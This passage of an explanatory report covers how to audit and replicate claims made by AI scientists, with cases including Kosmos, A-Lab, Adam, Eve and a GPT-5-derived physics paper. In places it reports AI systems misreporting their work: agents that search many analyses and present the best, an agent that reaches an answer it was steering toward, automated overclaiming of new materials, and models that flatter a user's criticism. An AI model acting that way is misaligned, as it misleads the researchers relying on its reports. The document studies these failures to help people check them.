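How strong this evidence is depends on how Kosmos found the correlation. A share of 0.39% means that 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well as CDO1. If Kosmos picked CDO1 from what was already known about it and then checked the correlation, a rank that high is impressive. If it searched thousands of genes for the best correlation, it was bound to find one like this. An auditor could check the work record to see which happened. If Kosmos searched, the auditor could build a fairer null model by shuffling the radiation responses among the cell lines, repeating the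 whole search each time, and counting how often the best gene reached 0.70.

The signature's results were harder to interpret. Its concordance was 0.613, meaning that it correctly ordered about 61% of pairs of patients whose order of relapse was known, compared with 50% for guessing. Few random signatures did as well. But more than a third of them had at least as large an effect on the hazard ratio, which measures how much faster the cancer returns as the score rises. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the signature as uncertain.

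An ordinary statistical test of the same hazard ratio gave a p-value of 0.007, but that test only compares the signature with no effect. The null model compares it with other sets of genes, many of which also predict relapse, perhaps because they reflect how fast the tumor is growing. The signature could therefore predict relapse without its 12 genes being special. Concordance is probably the fairer measure, because a hazard ratio also depends on how widely scores vary between patients, which differs between signatures. But an auditor should choose the measure and the threshold before seeing the results, because someone who chooses afterwards can pick the ones that give the verdict they want.

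A null model is useful only to the extent that it imitates chance accurately. Random sets of genes are a fair comparison if genes are interchangeable, but measurements of genes that work together tend to rise and fall together. An average of five related genes therefore varies more than an average of five unrelated ones, and may behave differently for that reason alone. Nusrat and Nusrat matched the number of genes and used the same measurements, and they suggest that a better model would also preserve the connections between genes.

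The larger limit is that each hypothesis was tested on the same data Kosmos had used. If, by chance, the cell lines with the most active CDO1 in this collection also responded most strongly to radiation, every analysis of these 16 cell lines would find the correlation again, however careful the auditor was. The null model shows that CDO1 stands out from most other genes in these cells, but only new measurements can show whether it would stand out in another 16 cell lines, or whether changing its activity would change the response to radiation.

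### Varying the analytic choices

A result that beats a null model may still depend on a choice that could reasonably have been made differently. The auditor lists the choices behind the result, finds defensible alternatives for each, and reruns the analysis with them.

Wang and colleagues did this for a 2022 study of old stars near the center of the Milky Way. The study had estimated the stars' spread from the center as about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or roughly 9,000 light-years. Its published description left open three ways to select the stars, two ways to treat the part of the sky near the plane of the galaxy, and two ways to handle a known bias in the distance measurements, which made 12 possible analyses. Wang and colleagues fixed all 12 before running any, and did not use the published value to choose between them.

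Estimates of the stars' spread ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one analysis gave the published value. The paper's main conclusion, that the stars are concentrated toward the center, was less sensitive to the choice of analysis, since every earlier attempt at reproduction had also found this. An auditor should therefore say which part of a claim survives. These results would cast doubt on a finding that contradicted consensus by putting the spread at 3.5 kiloparsecs, but not on one that said only that the stars cluster at the center.

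The range of 2.16 to 3.53 overstates the uncertainty, because the alternative analyses weren't equally good. The correction for the distance bias was in the original paper, and an astronomer would probably have known to apply it. The agents had read the number but didn't recognize that it mattered until they saw its effect in the 12 results. An analysis that leaves out a correction experts consider necessary is mistaken, and counting it as a reasonable alternative makes a sound result look fragile.

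The SEER-Repro project ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Its agents changed one analytic choice at a time in the 579 findings they had fully reproduced. They judged that some alternative would seriously affect the conclusion in 55 cases (9.5%), but only 14 of these were flagged by more than one of the six agent setups. A team member with medical expertise then examined ten of the flagged cases and found that nine did not show that a defensible alternative would change the conclusion, while one needed further study.

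In one of the nine cases, a bone cancer study had found no significant improvement in survival since the 1990s. An agent selected the patients using different registry codes, and the improvement became significant. But the new codes added 3,974 records and changed which diseases the study covered. The expert judged the original codes more defensible.

This suggests that most of the reproduced findings were fairly robust, but the expert checked only ten of the 55 flagged cases, and the project never tested the findings it had failed to reproduce. The published studies had also been through years of scrutiny. The vitamin D experiment, in which two agents reached opposite answers from the same survey, better shows what can happen when an agent is looking for a particular result.

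An auditor checking a new finding from an AI scientist should run every combination of defensible analysis choices if there are few enough. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 analyses, which an agent can often run in a day. If the effect appears in nearly all of them, the choice of analysis doesn't explain it. If it appears mainly in the version the AI scientist reported, the auditor should check the work record for how many of the others the system had already tried.

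### Testing the claim where it should also hold

An explanation usually has implications beyond the data that suggested it. Checking one of them can show that the explanation is wrong even when all the reported numbers are right.

Eulig's agents rejected the false statement planted in their instructions, but Eulig ran the experiment mainly to study wrong explanations. The agents used a simulation of a light detector buried in ice to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. Of the 28 runs, 20 used Claude Opus 4.6 and eight used two other models. In seven of the 28, the agent reported a result that held up under the conditions it had tested, but justified the result with incorrect physics.

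Three of these agents independently made the same mistake. A good way to separate muons from electrons is to measure the share of light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first flash. With the detector 10 meters away, that share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. The agents instead measured the share that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event, however long the event lasted. They got 69% for muons and 92% for electrons, an excellent separation, and concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst.

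In fact, muons do. Electrons produce much more light in total, so a few photons are more likely to arrive very late. These late photons lengthen the event, so most of the light falls in its first quarter. The agents' measure depended on the amount of light, but they had explained it as a difference in timing.

Moving the detector exposed the mistake. At 25 meters, where less light arrives, the agents' measure gave 51% for both particles, although a sharper burst from electrons should still have been visible. Testing on more events at 10 meters would not have exposed the mistake, because the separation at that distance was real. Some of Chauhan's agents had likewise predicted new data correctly with the wrong law. New data from the same conditions can confirm a pattern, but to test the explanation, the auditor has to change something that should affect the result if the explanation is right,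 or something that shouldn't.

Eulig recommends asking for the range over which a claim should hold and testing the claim at one point the agent had not used. This check caught the agents that had generalized too far. Catching the rest required recalculating their results with a measure already known to work, which nobody would have for a real discovery. Some of the agents correctly stated where their measure worked but were still wrong about why, so honest caveats were not enough.

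Existing data often allow similar tests, including checks for an effect where there should be none. The invented study of hay fever tablets claimed that they prevent deaths from heart disease, but the tablets can't prevent deaths from falling trees or plane crashes. If the long-term users in the records were also half as likely to die in such accidents, the difference would have to come from the way the AI scientist chose the patients. If the auditor corrected the comparison and still found fewer deaths from heart disease among users, but no fewer from accidents, the finding would be much harder to explain away.

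## Replicating the finding independently

An audit can only use the data the AI scientist already had. Replication tests the claim with new data or a new experiment, so it can also expose faults in the original measurements. But it misses any fault that the new test shares with the original.

### Three ways to run the test again

Researchers could check the earlier hypothetical claim that an antibiotic solution loses half its strength in 30 days at 25°C in several ways. The laboratory that reported it could repeat its own experiment. A second laboratory could replicate the experiment with its own staff, supplies and equipment. Or a chemist could test the claim by a different method, such as looking for the fragments the drug must leave behind if half of it has broken down.

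A repeat in the same laboratory can show whether the result came from chance or a one-off slip, such as a mislabeled bottle. It won't reveal that the incubator runs at 45°C instead of 25°C, because the new bottles go into the same incubator. A second laboratory would probably catch that. But if the drug is sticking to the glass rather than breaking down, every laboratory that uses the same kind of bottle will see the same loss. Looking for fragments of the drug would expose this mistake, because there would be none.

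| Fault | Repeat in the same laboratory | Same method in another laboratory | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or a one-off slip | Usually caught | Usually caught | Usually caught |
| Faulty incubator | Missed | Usually caught | Caught if it uses another incubator |
| Drug sticks to the glass | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Repeating a measurement in more laboratories doesn't correct an error they all share. Suppose a drug is stable but half of it sticks to the glass, and each laboratory's random error is typically 10 percentage points. Averaging the results of 25 laboratories cuts the random error to about 2 points, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. But the average measured loss would still be about 50%, so the laboratories would agree closely on a false result. OPERA's second measurement repeated the error of its first because both had the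 same fault.

A disagreement between two methods can be hard to interpret. If the chemist finds no fragments, the drug may be stable, or the instrument may be unable to detect them. The chemist can check by breaking down some of the drug and seeing whether the instrument detects the fragments.

### Adam and the yeast genes

The robot scientist Adam looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes in yeast. To test each candidate gene, it added chemicals related to the enzyme's reaction to ordinary yeast and to a strain that lacked the gene, then measured whether they changed the growth of the two strains differently. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) report that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and that 18 of them passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

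The team then searched the literature on the 20 genes and found that six of the hypotheses already had strong support. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. The six cases gave the team an unplanned test of the method, and Adam's growth experiments agreed with the literature in five of them.

The search also found a possible error. Adam had linked a gene called BCY1 to the enzyme glutaminase. The probability that chance explained the difference in growth was less than 1 in 10,000. But BCY1 was already known to regulate another protein, and losing that function could explain the difference by itself. Repeating the growth experiment would only have confirmed that the strains grow differently. Of the 18 significant results, 12 were new after excluding BCY1 and the five known genes.

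For a more direct test, the team purified the proteins made by three genes that Adam had linked to a single enzyme, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. They mixed each protein with the enzyme's starting materials, and the reaction took place in all three cases. Because this test used a different method, a fault in the growth experiments could not have produced the result.

But one of those three genes was among the six with earlier support, so the direct test covered only two of the 12 new findings. The other ten rested on Adam's growth measurements. R&D World's *Lab Robot Discovers Scientific Knowledge on its Own* is therefore too broad in reporting that manual experiments confirmed Adam's hypotheses as "both novel and correct". The people who confirmed them weren't outsiders, either. According to the University of Cambridge, its researchers on the team helped build Adam's model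 of yeast metabolism and also analyzed Adam's hypotheses.

King still describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself through cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Two well-confirmed genes are enough to support that claim, but they are little evidence of how often Adam was right. The 2009 paper calls the new knowledge "modest".

### The Chalmers system

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a successor that adds language models and automated reasoning to Eve, the robot King's team built after Adam (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and linked them to measurements of amino acids, which produced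 1,933 hypotheses. Language-model agents then designed experiments for a few of them.

A typical hypothesis was that more of an amino acid makes yeast better or worse at surviving a poison. The robot grew yeast with the poison, with the amino acid, and with both. It also tried a second amino acid that should have had no special effect.

Of nine hypotheses, three correctly predicted the effect on growth. Arginine made caffeine more harmful to yeast, glutamate made a compound called spermine more harmful, and aminoadipate partly protected against formic acid. In three other cases, the effect was the opposite of the prediction. Lysine, for example, protected yeast from a strong sugar solution, although the system had predicted harm. The team found no clear effect for the last three, one of which it checked only against data it already had.

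Brunnsåker and colleagues report no test by an outside laboratory, so "validates" in the announcement's title means that the system's own robot ran the experiment. The robot tested each hypothesis on a separate plate, with about ten cultures per condition. That many cultures reduce the influence of chance, but a problem with the plate or the growth medium could affect all of them.

The hypothesis about spermine assumed that adding glutamate would raise the amount of glutamate inside the cells. A second kind of measurement, mass spectrometry, which identifies chemicals by the mass of their molecules, showed no such rise. The effect on growth may be real, but a buildup of glutamate probably doesn't cause it.

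The aminoadipate result needs replication most. Aminoadipate and formic acid are both highly toxic to yeast, and Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that this may have distorted the result. For example, if each cuts growth by 80% and they act independently, 4% of normal growth should remain when the robot adds both. If the instrument can't register anything below 6%, the yeast will seem to grow 50% more than expected, which will look like protection in a statistical model. Another laboratory could test for this distortion by using much lower doses.

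Robot scientists are also starting to study genes that biologists know almost nothing about. *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* (2026) describes work on one of about 880 uncharacterized yeast genes. Unlike with Adam, the existing literature can't provide an accidental test of the method on these genes, so outside replication will matter more.

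### A-Lab's new compounds

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reports that in 17 days A-Lab tried to make 58 new compounds and succeeded with 41. The paper also describes how the laboratory identified what it had made.

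A-Lab's robots mix the ingredients, heat them, grind up the product and place it in an X-ray beam. Regularly spaced atoms scatter the X-rays into a pattern of peaks, whose angles depend on the spacing and whose heights depend on which atoms sit where. Machine-learning models compare the pattern with those of many compounds and propose a mixture that could explain it. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, another program then calculates the pattern this mixture should give and adjusts details such as the spacing and proportions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target makes up more than half of the sample, A-Lab counts the attempt as a success and moves on.

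A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the software calculated them from structures in the Materials Project, the database of computed compounds that had also supplied the targets. In all of those structures, each element has its own fixed positions, because standard calculations can't easily handle anything else. In many real compounds, which chemists call disordered, two elements share the same positions at random.

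Researchers led by Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London posted a first version of their critique six weeks after the A-Lab paper appeared. The published version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers the 41 compounds and two more that A-Lab's team had finished by hand. The researchers made no new samples, but recovered the X-ray data from the published graphs and refitted them. A-Lab's team had classed 36 of the 43 compounds as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one fault in 35 of those.

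| Fault | Samples (of 36) |
|---|---|
| No sign of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the X-ray data | 18 |
| Fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

One of the samples finished by hand shows how they reached such verdicts. It contained three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. In the predicted compound, the two metals occupied separate positions, which would have produced an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the data had no such peak. Chemists had also studied mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide for years. The two mix freely, and the spacing of the atoms depends on the proportions. The spacing is 4.214 angstroms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In the sample it was 4.203, about three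 quarters of the way from nickel oxide to magnesium oxide, as it should be in a random three-to-one mixture.

In other cases, X-rays could hardly have distinguished the predicted compound from a known one. Tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. A predicted ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony therefore gives nearly the same pattern as the known disordered version. A close fit to the predicted compound has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the known one fits just as well. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a new material should first try to explain the data with known compounds that the same ingredients could form.

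A-Lab's team published its correction in *Nature* in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) say that by "new" they had meant new to A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data. After analyzing the other 40 reported successes by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. The paper's original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, but "inorganic" has since replaced "novel".

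The two sides now disagree less than it appears from their numbers. The corrected paper counts an attempt as a success if it produced either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. Many of the samples that Leeman and colleagues classed as known disordered compounds can therefore count as successes for A-Lab. By that definition, A-Lab is fairly good at making a compound with a requested composition, but the claim that it discovered dozens of compounds is no longer supported.

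A-Lab's automated interpretation failed, but its X-ray data were good enough for outsiders to find the mistakes, even from printed graphs. The failure came from an assumption shared by prediction and interpretation, because the target compounds and the patterns used to recognize them came from the same database of ordered structures. A second laboratory that followed A-Lab's recipes would probably have made the same powders and measured the same patterns. If it had also relied on A-Lab's automated analysis, it would have wrongly confirmed the compounds as new. Leeman and colleagues used the same refinement program as A-Lab, but they also tried to fit the data with known compounds, and they found the error without repeating the synthesis.

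### Drug candidates from language models

Language-model systems mostly leave the laboratory work to people. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) describes two papers in *Nature* in which drugs proposed by such systems did well in tests on cells, and calls the results preliminary. Google's Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs and compounds as treatments for acute myeloid leukemia, and FutureHouse's Robin proposed treatments for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease.

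In the leukemia work, Google's collaborators tested the proposals on lab-grown cancer cells. At a very low concentration, about 13 nanomolar, one compound, KIRA6, halved the survival of the most sensitive of three cell types. Robin's best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. FutureHouse's scientists found that it made cultured retinal cells better at clearing away debris, which such cells do poorly in the disease. Robin analyzed the data, but *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) notes that Robin's analysis agent still needed prompts designed by experts to give reliable results.

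These tests came from the developers and their collaborators, so a laboratory with no stake in the system still needs to test both candidates. The same caution applies to OriGene, a system that proposed one new drug target each for liver and colorectal cancer. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) reports that both targets were "validated in patient-derived systems", meaning material grown from patients' own tissue. This material is closer to a real tumor than a standard cell line is, but testing on it is still far from testing in a patient.

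A success in cells is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish and very few become cancer drugs. To learn whether the system chose well, experimenters also have to test drugs chosen another way. The Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz did this on a small scale for liver scarring, using miniature livers grown from human cells. Two of the three kinds of drug that Co-Scientist suggested reduced the scarring, and neither of the two he had picked himself did. This is encouraging, but a random choice of three from the five would have included both that worked 30% of the time.

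### How often human findings replicate

In 2015 a large collaboration reported its attempts to replicate 100 psychology studies. Almost all the originals had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did. A similar project in experimental economics replicated 11 of 18 findings, or 61%. On average, the effects measured in the replications were about half their original size in psychology and two thirds in economics.

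There is no equivalent figure for AI scientists, because estimating one would require a random sample of their findings, and developers usually choose which ones to test. The Chalmers system's three correct predictions out of nine aren't comparable, because those hypotheses were being tested for the first time, whereas the psychology findings already had support from an experiment.

### Why one failure doesn't refute a claim

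A replication can fail even when the effect is real. A study's statistical power is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power, so even a well-planned replication of a true finding fails one time in five.

A replication's real power is often lower than calculated. Suppose an AI scientist reports that a supplement improves memory scores by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. A replication with 64 people in each group would have 80% power to detect it. But if the true effect is only half as large, as was typical in the psychology project, the same replication would have only about 29% power and would probably fail even though the supplement works. Restoring 80% power would take about 250 people per group, because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it.

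Bayes' rule shows how much a failed replication should count against a claim. Suppose the claim had a 50% chance of being true before the replication, and a false claim passes 5% of the time.

| Power of the replication | Chance the claim is true after a success | Chance the claim is true after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 17% |
| 29% | 85% | 43% |

If a replication with 80% power fails, the claim is probably false but still worth another test. A second such failure would cut its chance of being true to about 4%. A failed replication with 29% power hardly changes that chance, since it would probably have failed even if the claim were true.

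The size of the effect and its margin of error are a better guide than a count of passes and failures. If the replication finds an effect near zero and its margin of error excludes the original estimate, the two studies conflict. If the margin includes both zero and the original estimate, the replication was too small to be very informative. The judge and the replicators should agree on the sample size and on what would count as a failure before the experiment starts.

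A replication can also fail because the second laboratory did something different without knowing it. This is more likely when the original report leaves out details such as who supplied a chemical or how long a sample stood on the bench. If the original laboratory can still get the effect, the two groups should swap materials to see which change makes it disappear.

### Cost, and replication by robots

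Replication is slow and expensive. A project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer biology papers finished only 50 in about eight years. None of the 193 came with enough published detail to repeat without asking the original authors. Clinical trials, such as those of antibiotics for ulcers, also take time that robots can't shorten. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can cost almost nothing, with biomedical tests, which are slow, costly and only partly informative.

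Automated laboratories could make some replications much cheaper. Adam could start more than a thousand yeast experiments a day, and A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days. Automated laboratories also store their instructions as computer files, so a second laboratory with suitable equipment could run exactly the same steps. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest that research institutions should decide now how they will respond if such laboratories make experiments cheap.

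King's team has tried this with Eve. In 2022 it reported testing 74 statements, extracted by software from published papers, about how drugs affect genes in breast cancer cells. Two groups of researchers ran the experiments on two types of cell. The team found significant evidence that 43 of the statements were repeatable under the same conditions, but only 22 held up when the conditions changed. Some of the others may be true of different cells, or the experiments may have been too small to detect the effect. Both groups used Eve, so a fault in the robot could have affected all the results.

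The main risk in handing replication over to machines is that a hundred laboratories with the same robot and software can repeat a mistake like A-Lab's a hundred times in a week and agree perfectly. King argues that independent replication should span different laboratories and implementations, and that repeating a result on the same platform isn't enough. For a finding that contradicts consensus, that means testing by a laboratory that has no tie to the developer, uses its own analysis software, and takes at least one measurement that works on a different physical principle. With a limited budget, a judge will usually learn more from one such test than from ten more runs on the original machine.

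## Adversarial review by people and machines

Replication shows whether a finding holds up in a new test, and an adversarial reviewer's job is to think of the test that the finding is most likely to fail.

Ordinary peer review is seldom adversarial. Journal referees, who are mostly unpaid, read the manuscript and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Fa and Culjak call this a plausibility filter because referees ask whether the story is coherent, the methods are broadly acceptable and the contribution seems new. A false claim can meet all three criteria. An adversarial reviewer gets credit for finding a fault and may demand an experiment or analysis that the claimant never planned. Before that work starts, the reviewer and the claimant agree on which result would count as failure.

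Rewarding people for finding faults also encourages them to report faults that aren't there. A criticism is itself a claim, so the reviewer should say what observation would confirm it.

### How to run an adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the term "adversarial collaboration" for a study that opponents design together. In the earlier antibiotic example, suppose a chemist thinks that the solution barely changes in 30 days, instead of losing half its strength as the AI scientist reported. The chemist and the system's operator could proceed as follows:

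1. They agree on the exact wording of the claim, including the concentration and the temperature.
2. They find a measurement for which they predict different results. The operator expects about 50% of the drug to remain after 30 days, and the chemist expects at least 95%.
3. They set the limits in advance. If 60% or less remains, the chemist concedes. If 90% or more remains, the operator withdraws the claim. Anything in between leaves the question open.
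4. They choose an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter labels the bottles with a code, so that the people measuring them don't know which are old and which are fresh.
5. The arbiter adds some bottles with a known answer, such as fresh solution diluted to half strength, to check that the test can detect such a loss.
6. The arbiter reveals the code to both sides at once, and they publish the result whatever it is.

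An AI scientist can make the prediction, but a person has to accept the limits, because nobody can hold a system to a promise.

The method can also explain why two competent groups disagree. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who studied motivation at work, kept getting different results on whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. They designed experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and found that much of the difference came from their instructions. Latham had explained the reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had stated hers curtly, which an audit of either study's data would not have revealed.

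Agreeing on the test doesn't guarantee that anyone will change their mind. Supporters of two theories of consciousness approved the predictions for a large experiment published in 2025. Some predictions of each theory failed, but neither side abandoned its theory. Outsiders could still see which predictions had failed, which matters because the person judging a surprising finding is usually an outsider.

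### Robert Wood and the N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, reported a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He detected it by eye, when a faint spark or a dimly glowing screen seemed to get slightly brighter. Dozens of scientists, most of them French, soon reported seeing the effect too, but many physicists elsewhere saw nothing.

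One of these was Robert Wood, an American expert in optics. He visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature*. Wood asked an observer to watch a glowing screen and say when his hand was blocking the rays. The observer never got it right, reporting changes while Wood held his hand still and noticing none when he moved it.

Blondlot also used an aluminum prism to spread the rays into a spectrum and measured where the bright lines fell. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept finding the lines in the same places. In another experiment, holding a steel file near the eyes was supposed to make a dim clock face easier to see. Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood, and the observer reported the same improvement.

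Blondlot had photographs too, in which the spark looked brighter under N-rays. But the experimenter moved the photographic plate by hand between exposures with and without the rays. Wood pointed out that slightly longer exposures on one side could have produced the difference.

Blondlot's team could have repeated the original experiments indefinitely and kept getting the same result, because the observers' expectations were producing it. Wood's tests worked because he knew something the observers didn't, such as whether the prism was there. A French journal later proposed a similar test that needed no visitor. Blondlot would have received identical sealed boxes, some containing metal that supposedly gave off N-rays and some containing lead, and tried to tell them apart. Ten right answers in a row would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 attempts. Blondlot declined, saying the phenomena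 were too delicate.

### Nature's investigation of the memory of water

In June 1988 *Nature* published a paper from the laboratory of Jacques Benveniste, an immunologist near Paris, about an antibody that makes certain white blood cells release their contents. The antibody still seemed to work after the researchers had diluted it so much that probably not one molecule was left. Newspapers called this the memory of water. If the finding was true, chemists were badly wrong about why substances have effects. Some of Benveniste's coauthors, in Israel, Italy and Canada, had reported similar results.

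The journal's editor, John Maddox, had published the paper on condition that he could investigate. He arrived in July with Walter Stewart, a scientist who looked into research misconduct, and James Randi, a magician who exposed fake psychics.

A researcher measured the reaction by counting under a microscope how many cells still took up a dye. Most of the first four runs the visitors watched seemed to support Benveniste. They then ran three more under a stricter procedure, in which nobody who handled or counted the samples knew what was in them. Randi sealed the code identifying the samples in an envelope and taped it to the ceiling. In these runs the antibody worked at ordinary concentrations, so the cells and the counting were evidently sound, but the extreme dilutions had no effect.

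The investigators also found that the laboratory's published repeat counts varied less than chance alone should make them vary. If a sample contains about 80 stained cells on average, the counts should vary by about 9 (the square root of 80). Someone who knows the first count can unconsciously steer the second toward it. A referee who saw only the averages could not have noticed that the counts were too close.

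### Are hostile visits fair?

Benveniste compared the investigation to a witch hunt. He complained that none of the visitors worked in his field, that they had judged years of research in five days, and that the atmosphere had put great pressure on his staff. These are reasonable complaints about how to treat colleagues, and Wood had also deceived his hosts. But Benveniste's team had accepted the stricter procedure and raised no objection to it before Maddox's team revealed the results.

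Whether three failures were enough depends on how often the effect should have appeared. Benveniste's laboratory acknowledged that the experiment sometimes stopped working for months. If a real effect appears in 70% of runs, three runs will all fail less than 3% of the time. If it appears in 40%, they will all fail about 22% of the time. The two sides had not agreed on an expected success rate, so Benveniste could still say that the visitors had come when the experiment wasn't working. Researchers in London settled the matter more fairly in 1993, when they repeated the experiment blind on a larger scale and found no effect.

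A fairer visit would include a specialist chosen by the claimant and a number of runs fixed in advance. It would also last long enough for the staff to work at their normal pace.

Blinding an AI scientist is much easier than blinding a human one, because an agent doesn't get tired and a reviewer can repeat the test hundreds of times. Suppose an agent reports that one gene is more active in patients who recover. A reviewer can make ten copies of the data, shuffle the outcomes in nine of them, replace the gene names with codes in all ten, and ask a fresh agent to analyze each copy. If the agents report an equally strong effect in most of the copies, they are finding patterns in noise.

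### A physics paper with an idea from GPT-5

To expose a mistake in a theoretical argument, a critic has to find a case that the argument gets wrong, because blinding can't reveal the mistake. A critic found such a case for a paper by Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, which *Physics Letters B* accepted in 2025 after peer review. Hsu says in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the paper's main idea came from GPT-5.

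Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asked whether quantum mechanics could be nonlinear without contradicting relativity. In a nonlinear version, the law that governs how a system changes would depend on the system's state, which it doesn't in ordinary quantum mechanics.

Relativity has no universal "now", so physicists can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions must not depend on the choice. One way to check this is to push a slice forward slightly at one point and then at a distant point, which should give the same result as doing so in the opposite order. GPT-5 suggested applying this requirement, which comes from Tomonaga and Schwinger's formulation of quantum theory, to nonlinear theories.

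Hsu applied the resulting test to three theories. In the first, based on work by Steven Weinberg, what happens at each point depends on the average value of a quantity at that same point. In the other two, it also depends on values at other points, and both failed. The first theory passed as long as operations at distant points don't interfere with each other, but Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution would not preserve that condition, so it would fail too.

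Hsu had one model propose each step while others checked it. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri says that when the models agree after a few rounds, the idea is probably a good one. That inference is risky if the models share errors. The journal's review did contribute something, since the notes for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI* (2025), an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, describe the third theory as a "referee-driven test case".

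#### The criticism

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, tried the test on theories already known to be linear or nonlinear. Some linear theories fail because they connect distant points directly, while Weinberg's nonlinear theory, which connects no distant points, passes. Oppenheim concluded that the test detects whether a theory is local (what happens at a point depends only on that point) rather than whether it is linear. His method, like replacing "three" with "two" in a proof about 3SAT, applies the argument to a case with a known answer.

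Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified the real obstacle to nonlinear theories about 35 years earlier. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles, whose spins always turn out opposite. Before anyone measures, the average spin of Bob's particle is zero. If Alice measures hers and finds it up, Bob's is down, and its average becomes −1. In Weinberg's theory, the law governing Bob's particle depends on that average, so the law changes as soon as Alice measures, however far away she is. She could use this to signal faster than light. GPT-5's test involves neither entanglement nor measurement, so it does not detect this problem.

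Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, disputed the argument that Weinberg's version would eventually fail. In the standard way of writing the equation, the fields evolve as they would in the ordinary theory without interactions. Operations at distant points therefore still don't interfere with each other, and the theory continues to pass the test. Diósi also pointed out that if Hsu were right, a well-known approximate theory of gravity that uses this kind of equation would be inconsistent.

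Oppenheim and Diósi both reject Hsu's argument, but they don't fully agree about Weinberg's theory. Oppenheim holds that it violates relativity. Diósi says that it allows effects to travel faster than light but that its predictions still don't depend on how one slices spacetime.

#### Hsu's reply

Hsu replied in the comments on Oppenheim's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He pointed to the third theory, by Kaplan and Rajendran, who believe it escapes Gisin and Polchinski's objection. The theory fails the new test, so Hsu suggested that the test may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He added that a closer look is worthwhile because physicists still propose nonlinear theories. Oppenheim maintains in his paper that Gisin and Polchinski's objection does apply to Kaplan and Rajendran's theory.

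Kajuri agrees that the test catches nonlocality, but thinks it could still be useful for ruling out theories whose nonlocality is well hidden. He also raises a problem that GPT-5 missed. In the late 1990s Torre and Varadarajan showed that evolving quantum fields between arbitrary slices generally doesn't work in the usual mathematical framework, a result that may undermine the paper's starting point. Hsu replied that their result concerns evolution between distant slices, whereas his test concerns very small steps.

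These replies give some reason to think the test is useful, but they don't answer Oppenheim's example of linear theories that fail it, or Diósi's argument about Weinberg's version. The paper's general claim, that nonlinearity itself causes the conflict with relativity, therefore lacks support. Most physicists already expected such a conflict, which may have made the argument easier to accept.

The problem was hard to see. Oppenheim at first thought the paper correct but unnecessary, then changed his mind after a closer look. In his blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Peter Woit called the paper nonsense but acknowledged that an expert needs some effort to find the flaws. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder commented on the post that "nonsense" was somewhat harsh, and that many papers by people in the same field confuse similar concepts. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes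 research built around a core idea*, Hsu himself warns that even experts can miss an AI's mistakes.

Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper. None found the error until he prompted them, and GPT-5.1 then called his challenge "exactly the right one". Those models are now a year old, but the pattern is still a reason for caution, because a model that tends to please its user might have agreed just as readily with a mistaken criticism. A judge who wants a model's opinion of a criticism should also show it, in a separate session, a plausible criticism known to be wrong and see whether the model rejects it.

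### How well machines review

Critics with Oppenheim's knowledge are scarce, and checking takes time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey in which 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. In their own project, Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result.

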